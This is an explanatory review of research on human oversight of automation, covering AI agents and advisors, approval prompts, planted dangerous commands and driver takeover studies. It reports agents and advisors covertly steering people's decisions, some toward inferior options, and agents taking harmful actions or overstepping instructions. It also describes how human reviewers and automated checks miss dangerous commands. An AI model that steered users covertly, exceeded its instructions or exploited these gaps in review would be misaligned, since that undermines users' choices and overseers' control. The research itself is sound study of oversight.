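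On the four analytical decisions, people chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. The effect of the agent's lean was 72 percentage points, which is a better measure of deference because the 86% includes choices that matched the lean by coincidence. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the lean determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, people would have made the same choice either way, and the randomly assigned lean matched their choice half the time, which adds the 14 points that bring the total to 86%.

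KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a side, and that on 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did.

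The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agents' leans on the earlier decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Those earlier decisions, such as what to measure and which farms to include, can change the estimate, which bears on the recommendation. Testing only whether people resisted the agent's final advice would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence.

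Participants' own accounts did not reveal this influence either. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and 52% felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The last figure is partly to be expected, because people who justify a method normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them, but an interviewer would still have learned little about the agent's role.

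The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither people's trust in AI nor their research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, so a trust questionnaire might not have helped. But with only 50 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences between types of people.

The main effect is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from one task with invented data. The participants knew the statistics but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started, which matters more for the borderline results than for the 72-point effect.

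The agents also had instructions to favour one side, and they rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, and people might then defer to it less. But it might still favour one side, since the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers ran it without an assigned lean.

### Whether the deference was wise

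The trial shows that the agents changed people's decisions, but not that the decisions became worse. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. Someone with an hour to finish may reasonably accept a competent colleague's view on such a question. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the design also cannot distinguish people who found the argument convincing from people who just went along with it.

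Researchers have to build a worse option into the task to show that deference did harm. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues did this in a trial that the blog Nonalgorithmic describes in *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Their 233 participants rated options for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI advisor. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be inferior. Some advisors were neutral, while others had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option.

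The steering advisors multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Most people still called these advisors helpful. The researchers can say that people were worse off by the standard of the task, but only because they decided in advance which option was best. That decision is easier to defend for a fictional fitness tracker than for a way of handling a fight with a friend.

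Another possible standard is the user's own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), each participant saw three advisors, built from that participant's value profile, respond to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor matched both the decision the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants chose which advisor they would rather ask, and which they would let draft a message or act for them.

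With this approach, a researcher could count it as a failure when people hand a task to an advisor that contradicts their values, even if nobody else would call the advice wrong. But the result would depend heavily on the value profile. People's values also conflict and change, so someone who departs from their profile may have learned something from the conversation.

### Heavy reliance on a very accurate assistant

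A reasonable objection to this line of research is that people should rely heavily on an assistant that is nearly always right. The farming study offers some support for this. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. These figures show the agent's benefit only if the two groups were equally capable to begin with, but the gap is large. An analyst who lets an agent choose between two sound methods but avoids a serious coding error is probably better off.

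Ibrahim and colleagues reply that better models make overreliance more important to measure, because their remaining errors are more convincing and harder to detect. That is true, but a user who becomes much worse at catching errors can still end up with far fewer mistakes. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half the errors, so that 5% get through. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and the user catches only a tenth of its errors, 0.9% get through, although one of those could do serious harm.

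Delegating work to an agent is a worse trade-off when the agent is less reliable. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who took a company's data science hiring test with the help of an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, so a measure of productivity alone would have favoured people whose work was less sound. Experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the problem down and examine the agent's work. Delegation may not have caused the invalid solutions, because people who know less may both delegate more and make more mistakes.

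Whether heavy reliance is right also depends on why a person is involved. If the aim is a sound analysis, accuracy and cost are the right tests, and frequent deference may be harmless. But if someone is paying for an independent judgement, deference defeats the purpose even when the agent is right. Suppose a cooperative hires five analysts and all five recommend ending the advisory service. If they all used the same agent with the same default preferences, the cooperative may have paid five times for what is close to one opinion. Checking the reports for errors would not reveal this, because all five could be free of errors.

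## Noticing failures: monitoring automation and approving an agent's actions

The user of an AI agent either approves its actions as they come up or lets it work and watches for problems. Either way, the user must notice occasional failures among many actions that go well. Human factors researchers have long studied how people miss such failures, mostly under the name "complacency", which means checking too seldom.

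### The complacency experiments

Much of this research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer program that puts several simplified cockpit jobs on one screen. A participant steers a drifting marker back to a target, switches pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watches gauges for malfunctions. Experimenters can automate some of the work, and they decide in advance when the automation will fail.

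Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do a flight simulation of this kind in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

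After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. But when watching for malfunctions was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently and reliability made no difference, so they could evidently do the job when they gave it their full attention.

People can be very poor at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability stays constant. In the experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, even the better group caught only about half of the failures. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not overcome the problem. A developer who answers email while a coding agent works is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks.

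### When a missed failure is a sign of complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that these experiments did not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks cannot watch the gauges all the time, and shouldn't try, so even an ideal monitor would miss some failures. They argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person looked at the gauges less often than an ideal monitor would have.

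A simple model shows how to calculate what an ideal monitor would do. Each check costs *c*, because it takes time from other work. Failures that need a person occur at a rate of λ per minute, and each costs *k* for every minute that it goes unnoticed. If the person checks every *T* minutes, a failure lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before they see it, so:

cost per minute = c/T + λkT/2

The average loss is lowest when the time between checks is T = √(2c/λk). Suppose a monitor loses 1 point for each check and 4 points for each minute a failure goes unnoticed, and failures occur every 50 minutes on average. The ideal monitor then checks every five minutes. If the experimenters count any failure not responded to within one minute as missed, this monitor will miss four out of five failures without being complacent. Someone who checks only every 15 minutes is complacent, and loses about 0.67 points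 a minute instead of 0.40.

Researchers cannot reliably distinguish these two people by detection rates alone, but they can with an eye tracker, which records when a person looks at each gauge. They can then compare the person's actual checking with the ideal. Where people have to click to open a reading, a computer log serves the same purpose. Gaze data are imperfect, because people can look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

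*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation with one automated task. In the simple formula above, rarer failures justify rarer checks, but in this more detailed model the best checking strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Researchers therefore have to work out the ideal strategy for each task. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for how they monitored it. This answers part of the objection, though the result depends on the penalties the researchers assigned, and participants may have had other priorities.

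Researchers have no standard values for the effort of supervising an AI agent or the harm from noticing its failures late. A log may show that a user opened the agent's list of changes twice in an hour, but a researcher cannot call that complacent without estimates of how often the agent fails and how much a delay in noticing matters.

### The lumberjack effect

Designers might hope to keep people alert by automating less. Most of the evidence on this comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a machine does more of a given type of work, or when it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. While the automation worked, more of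 it generally went with better performance and a lighter workload. When it failed, people with more automation did worse and were less aware of what was happening. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the ranks. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that it got worse with every step. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take over after it failed. Six experiments compared automation that only supplied information with automation that also helped choose the action, and for these the figures were 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that letting automation help choose the action is particularly risky, which is relevant to AI agents that choose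 their own actions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence. The ranks also reflect only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize artificial experiments, think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Crews used a computer system to carry out test procedures, with either manual control or one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and their situation awareness appeared to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little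 use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong failure. The valve was part of the plant, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a support system that recommends a wrong step. A support system that keeps working might well help operators deal with a broken valve. They also object that the measure of situation awareness covered which readings were important, not what they were. The study did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of touch with the process.

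The point about the valve is convincing, but it doesn't establish that the effect occurs in real control rooms, which Wickens and colleagues agree is still an open question. It would be just as easy to read too much into studies of AI agents. For example, a study in which developers use a coding agent to fix somebody else's bug measures how well the agent helps with bugs, but not whether those developers would notice a bug that the agent had introduced.

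### What an approval rate can and cannot show

AI companies have tried to keep people involved by having agents ask before they act. Claude Code, for example, shows the user a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and asks for a yes or no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97% and took this as a sign that many users were approving prompts out of habit, though most of the commands were probably safe.

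An approval rate cannot show how well people review. In this invented example, an agent shows 1,000 prompts, of which 10 would do harm.

| Reviewer | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all the harm but is overcautious | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Stops none of the harm | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |

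Two of these reviewers have the same approval rate, although one prevented all the harm and the other prevented none. The perfect reviewer approves more prompts than either. A person who rejected 30 prompts at random would have nearly a three-in-four chance of missing all ten harmful ones. Researchers therefore need to know the hits and false alarms separately, as with alarms.

Comparing approval rates for different kinds of request does not solve this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully because plans are written in ordinary language and arrive before the work starts. But they may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, rather than because they caught a mistake.

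Approval rates also leave out everything users have told the agent not to ask about. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If users exempt the commands they always approve, the remaining prompts should be more worrying than average, and that alone might explain a lower approval rate.

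### Auto-approval, interruptions and the agent's own questions

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stopping it when something goes wrong.

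That is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also stopped it because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed what they wanted. A rise from 5% to 9% could therefore mean better supervision, more ambitious tasks or less patience. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to count the errors users failed to interrupt.

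On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops are requests for approval or confirmation before an action. These stops could reduce the need for constant watching, but a user who waits for them assumes that no question means no problem, much as a driver assumes the lane is clear when the blind-spot light is off. The number of questions does not show how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

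Human oversight was also less common on harder work. Among actions agents took through Anthropic's interface for developers, 87% of those on simple tasks had some form of oversight, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks.

### A planted dangerous command

Unlike an approval rate, seeded errors can show whether reviewers reject the prompts they should, because the experimenters know which ones those are. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to block risky actions.

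| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the check alone, because testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check let through.

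Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in Parasuraman's experiments, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve actions from the start.

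Anthropic was testing its own product, in support of a change it wanted to make. The testers were working on a stranger's project in a test environment, so they had little to lose, and they might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But they also knew someone was assessing them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless prompts. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to easily explain, but the 13.6% figure may not hold for people working on their own code.

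Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model judged the harm.

The automatic check should be tested as carefully as the people. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. It is unclear how many people review every action carefully, but the planted commands suggest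 that a minority do.

### Judging an agent's plan

Reviewing a plan ought to be easier than reviewing hundreds of commands. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. For each of six everyday tasks, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some neither. Three of the plans had flaws.

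Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 participants who could not change anything. He et al. report how often trust matched the quality of the plan, and the table's trust figures are derived from those rates.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
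| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. The measure that He and colleagues used doesn't show this. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, and calibrated trust averaged about 50% in every group. With equal numbers of sound and flawed plans, a person who trusted every plan would also score 50%.

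Another problem with the scoring is that the question was about the outcome, but He and colleagues compared the answers with the quality of the plan. As a result, people who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated even though the agent usually made the payment correctly, and those who trusted the Japan plan counted as calibrated even though the agent nearly always chose an itinerary that did not match the request. A test of whether people can judge plans should either ask about the plan or score the answers against what happened.

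Letting people edit plans and check actions had mixed effects. The flawed currency plan put two exchanges into one step, so the agent made only one. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10–13% succeeded with editing. Checking each action helped on the Japan trip, where success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. But people also damaged sound plans, and on the alarm task success fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it. Across all six tasks, success ranged from 47% to 56%, with no consistent benefit from involvement.

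The people who could edit plans may not have known this agent well enough to recognise a bad one, since they had only a tutorial and one example. Lack of effort is not an obvious explanation, because 104 of the 121 edited at least one plan, and involvement made the work more demanding. If supervision were measured by counting edits or corrections, they would have scored as active supervisors even when they made things worse.

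### Does the design of agents undermine oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the fault lies largely with how companies build and deploy agents. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. An agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and spreads them across places that may change or disappear. Approval requests appear at points that suit the agent's work, whether or not the user has followed the steps leading up to them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that companies cannot treat a person's approval as a safeguard unless they also design for that person's attention.

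They also describe a feedback loop. If a company uses approvals as a sign of success when it trains a model, tired users who approve whatever sounds fluent will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. This is a reasonable worry, but the paper does not show that the loop has occurred in a deployed agent.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise during a long task. They accept that better explanations and tools would help, but think these cannot make up for exhaustion or for an employer who rewards speed. They want users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and to review related actions together. Employers could also schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks.

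To check whether oversight is working, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss one. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people take longer over more complex actions, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Planted errors are much the best of these measures because they show what reviewers miss. Without that record, a falling review time is ambiguous, since experienced users may review faster because they recognise safe commands at a glance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on the measures.

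### The case for stepping in only when needed

Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its results with planted commands support that view. If a reviewer stops 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, another 50 prompts will probably achieve little. It would make more sense to save the reviewer's attention for the decisions that need it. Mitchell and colleagues also want designers to treat attention as scarce.

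The complacency experiments suggest a limit to this. People monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but users leave an agent to work so that they can do something else. They may then notice a failure only if something alerts them. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval when the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. So the person is brought in rarely, when the agent is already in difficulty, which is the position Bainbridge described. Researchers should plant errors in these rare prompts too, since how well a person catches errors in routine prompts may be a poor predictor of how well they catch them in rare ones.

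Whether a person can safely wait to check also depends on how the harm builds up. Checking at intervals, as in the formula for the ideal monitor, suits failures that do more harm the longer they last. A user can let an agent redraft a report for an hour and look in occasionally, because the main risk is a wasted hour. But if the agent emails the wrong customer in the third minute, a check in the fifth is too late, so a person needs to review the email before the agent sends it.

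## Taking back control of an automated vehicle

A person who notices that automation is failing still has to take over, and researchers have measured that step most thoroughly in cars. Level 2 systems steer and control the speed while the driver watches the road. Level 3 systems let the driver look away, to read or watch a film, but the driver must take over when the car signals. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator does another task until the car sounds a takeover request, and researchers time the response.

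### A takeover, second by second

In a hypothetical example, a car drives itself at 120 km/h while the driver types on a phone. The car detects a broken-down lorry 233 metres ahead, which it will reach in seven seconds.

| Time | Event | Name of the interval since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car sounds a takeover request | – |
| 0.6 s | The driver looks up from the phone | Gaze reaction time |
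| 1.0 s | The driver's eyes settle on the road | Road fixation time |
| 1.7 s | The driver's hands reach the wheel | Hands-on time |
| 2.7 s | The driver turns the wheel by 2° | Takeover time |
| 5.0 s | The car is steady in the next lane | Lane-changing time |
| 7.0 s | The car would have hit the lorry | Time budget |

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by 2° or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down. But *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers and listed ten different definitions, with steering thresholds from 0.25° to 10° and braking thresholds from 0.036% to 10%.

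A low threshold for steering input can end the timing when a driver is only steadying the wheel, while a high one ends it late and may miss a gentle correction. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017, *Coming Back into the Loop*) found that drivers often touched the wheel or brake without trying to avoid anything, so they used software to find where each deliberate avoidance manoeuvre began and then checked every case by hand.

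Studies also differ in which event they time. In Cao and colleagues' review, 25 papers timed the driver's first manoeuvre and 30 timed when the driver switched the automation off, which may take only a button press. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, explain that under the international definition, timing ends at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean that the driver is physically ready, and others that the driver is consciously controlling the car. Liang and colleagues prefer conscious control, partly because the time people take to put their hands back on the wheel hardly varies between situations.

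### What makes takeovers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of takeover times, with 520 mean or median times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest time came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

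Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect. The table gives the average differences, with an asterisk marking those that come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Having one's eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
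| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |

Age made no consistent difference, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

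Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it, because they use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they think they need to. For example, a driver who has 15 seconds and takes over in four might have been able to do it in two.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, matches what Zhang and colleagues found about time budgets but differs on other factors. It links urgent requests to takeover times about 37% longer and heavier traffic to shorter times, whereas they found the opposite for both. Effects on takeover time seem to depend heavily on which studies reviewers include and how they classify situations.

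### How much warning drivers need

Most AI agents can pause until a person responds, but a car on a motorway can't, so engineers need to know how much warning drivers need. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, yet one of the earliest found that drivers given that long had poor situation awareness, meaning a weak grasp of what was happening around them. The right warning time also depends on speed. Another experiment found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

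Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and propose that cars should set the budget case by case:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is time for the driver to finish the manoeuvre, plus a margin in case the prediction is wrong. To estimate its size, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the budgets that ten studies recommended. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, so most of the budget was for the time after the driver's first input.

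The 6-second figure is less reliable than it looks because eight of the ten studies recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. If they had tested longer budgets, they might have recommended those, and the buffer would have been larger.

Liang and colleagues also argue that more warning helps only up to a point. If the request comes too early, the driver may see no hazard and dismiss it as a false alarm. They expect outcomes to improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, and they propose experiments to test this hypothesis. Where the peak falls would also depend on what counts as a good outcome. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another, where the goal was takeovers that were efficient as well as safe, the chosen budget was ten seconds.

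### Measuring how well the driver takes over

Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by what the car does afterwards. The most common measure of safety margin in Cao and colleagues' review was minimum time to collision, which 17 papers used. Time to collision is how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 60 metres behind one travelling at 20. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is six seconds. At that moment the rear car signals its driver to take over. The table compares two drivers who keep a steady speed until they brake, then slow by 4 metres per second every second.

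| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off the automation | after 1 s | after 3 s |
| Starts to brake | after 4 s | after 3 s |
| Gap when braking starts | 20 m | 30 m |
| Time to collision when braking starts | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Smallest gap | 7.5 m | 17.5 m |

Driver A took back control three times as fast as the other driver but came much closer to a crash. If researchers had instead measured the time until each driver braked, Driver A would have been slower.

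Driver A's time to collision kept falling briefly after A braked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) states that time to collision rises only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, at a rate greater than the closing speed squared divided by the gap. For A this threshold was 10² ÷ 20, or 5 metres per second squared, but A braked at only 4. For B the threshold was only 3.3.

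Minimum time to collision misses some dangerous situations. When two cars travel five metres apart at the same speed, the gap between them is not closing, so the measure shows no danger, even though the driver behind would have almost no chance of avoiding a crash if the car in front braked.

Other measures of quality have their own problems. Peak acceleration is high whenever a driver brakes or swerves hard, whether from panic or because the situation required it. The standard deviation of lane position, which 19 papers used, measures how much the car wanders from side to side. It suits takeovers on a clear road, but a driver who properly swerves around an obstacle will score badly. Collisions are the plainest measure, but they are usually too rare to compare two designs in a small experiment.

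### Slow takeovers and late braking

Louw and colleagues tested whether slow takeovers lead to crashes. In a simulator, 75 drivers travelled at about 70 miles per hour under automation. For 100 seconds at a time, some saw the road normally, while a grey fog on the screens partly or completely hid it from others. Some also did a quiz or memory task. Then the view cleared and the car alerted drivers to check the road and decide whether to take over. In two of the six events, the vehicle ahead braked hard three seconds later.

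Drivers with a clear view switched off the automation after 3.7 seconds on average, and those in heavy fog without a task after 4.5 seconds. But the groups started to avoid the vehicle ahead after similar times, averaging 4.7 to 5.1 seconds, with no significant difference between them. Late avoidance predicted collisions, but long takeover times did not. In every collision, the driver began to brake or steer when less than about 3.3 seconds remained before impact.

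Takeover time was a poor predictor of which drivers would brake too late to avoid a collision. The design of the experiment may have weakened the link, because timing began three seconds before there was anything to avoid. When the takeover request and the hazard appear together, the driver's first input is more likely to be the start of the avoidance manoeuvre.

Timing did not fully explain who crashed either. All the drivers who crashed had only braked, whereas some who reacted just as late avoided a crash by steering. Louw and colleagues excluded 26 of 150 cases, mostly because they could not identify a deliberate manoeuvre.

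Response speed is therefore a poor measure for ranking drivers or designs. In the meta-analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. A sudden hazard can produce both a fast response and a bad outcome, so this association does not mean that responding quickly causes crashes. Takeover time is still useful for checking whether drivers can respond within the time budget.

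### Why the average hides the danger

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Suppose ten drivers take 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 3.8 and 6.7 seconds. Seven of them are faster than the average, which is 2.72 seconds, the same as in Zhang and colleagues' collection. If they have six seconds to take over, one of the ten crashes, even though the average is less than half the time available.

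The average becomes even more misleading if the slowest driver never responds. Zhang and colleagues note that studies leave such drivers out of the mean because they have no takeover time. In the example, the average would fall to 2.28 seconds, so a driver's failure to respond would make the result look better. Researchers should report how many drivers failed to take over within the time budget, along with the slowest times.

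Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions with longer average times (a correlation of 0.82), so averages give some information about slow drivers. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot establish what time budget would be safe.

### Failures without a request

Sometimes the automation fails without alerting the driver, which researchers call a silent failure. For example, a car may start to follow the wrong line on the road. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) simulated this on a bend by adding a steering error that made the car drift quickly or slowly towards the edge of the road. Drivers pulled a lever behind the wheel to take over.

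Mole and colleagues measured how much time drivers had left, when they responded, before the car would have crossed the edge of the road. For each extra second that the failure allowed, drivers responded about 0.64 seconds later and had about 0.36 seconds more to spare. Mole and colleagues estimate that a driver who would leave the road in three seconds responds after about 1.6 seconds, with 1.4 left, while a driver who has five seconds responds after about 2.9, with 2.1 left. The slower response is safer because it leaves more time, so a researcher who compared only reaction times would wrongly conclude that the faster response was safer.

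About 61% of the variation in the safety margin came from differences between responses by the same driver, and 35% from differences between drivers, so one takeover is weak evidence of how well a particular driver takes over. A listening task that occupied drivers' minds cut the margin by only about 0.1 seconds on average, but it probably also made their responses less consistent.

Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of the trials, but the steering went wrong to some degree in every trial, which gave them good reason to stay alert. On a real motorway, a driver might go months without a failure.

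A takeover request does little good if it comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real vehicles asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they drifted out of their lanes. Hardly anyone could respond in that time, so the driver would have had to notice the problem without the car's help.

Drivers also take over from Level 2 systems without being asked, so researchers have no request from which to measure response time. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and studied 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

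Drivers were often still in danger just after taking over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. A test that stops at the driver's first input would miss the most dangerous moment in many of these takeovers. But the data include only people who did take over, so they cannot show how often drivers fail to notice that they should.

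### Practice and realism

In Louw and colleagues' experiment, all the collisions happened in the first of the two dangerous events. Practice may explain this, and it can also make drivers in experiments look better prepared than they are. In 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition. This gives researchers more data, but most of the measurements come from people who have recently rehearsed. For a driver who rarely has to take over, the first attempt in the experiment is the most realistic, so researchers should report it separately.

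Long experience outside the laboratory, which an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce, may have the opposite effect. The International Organization for Standardization's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) warns that drivers with long experience of a system that seldom hands back control can come to trust it too much and take over less well.

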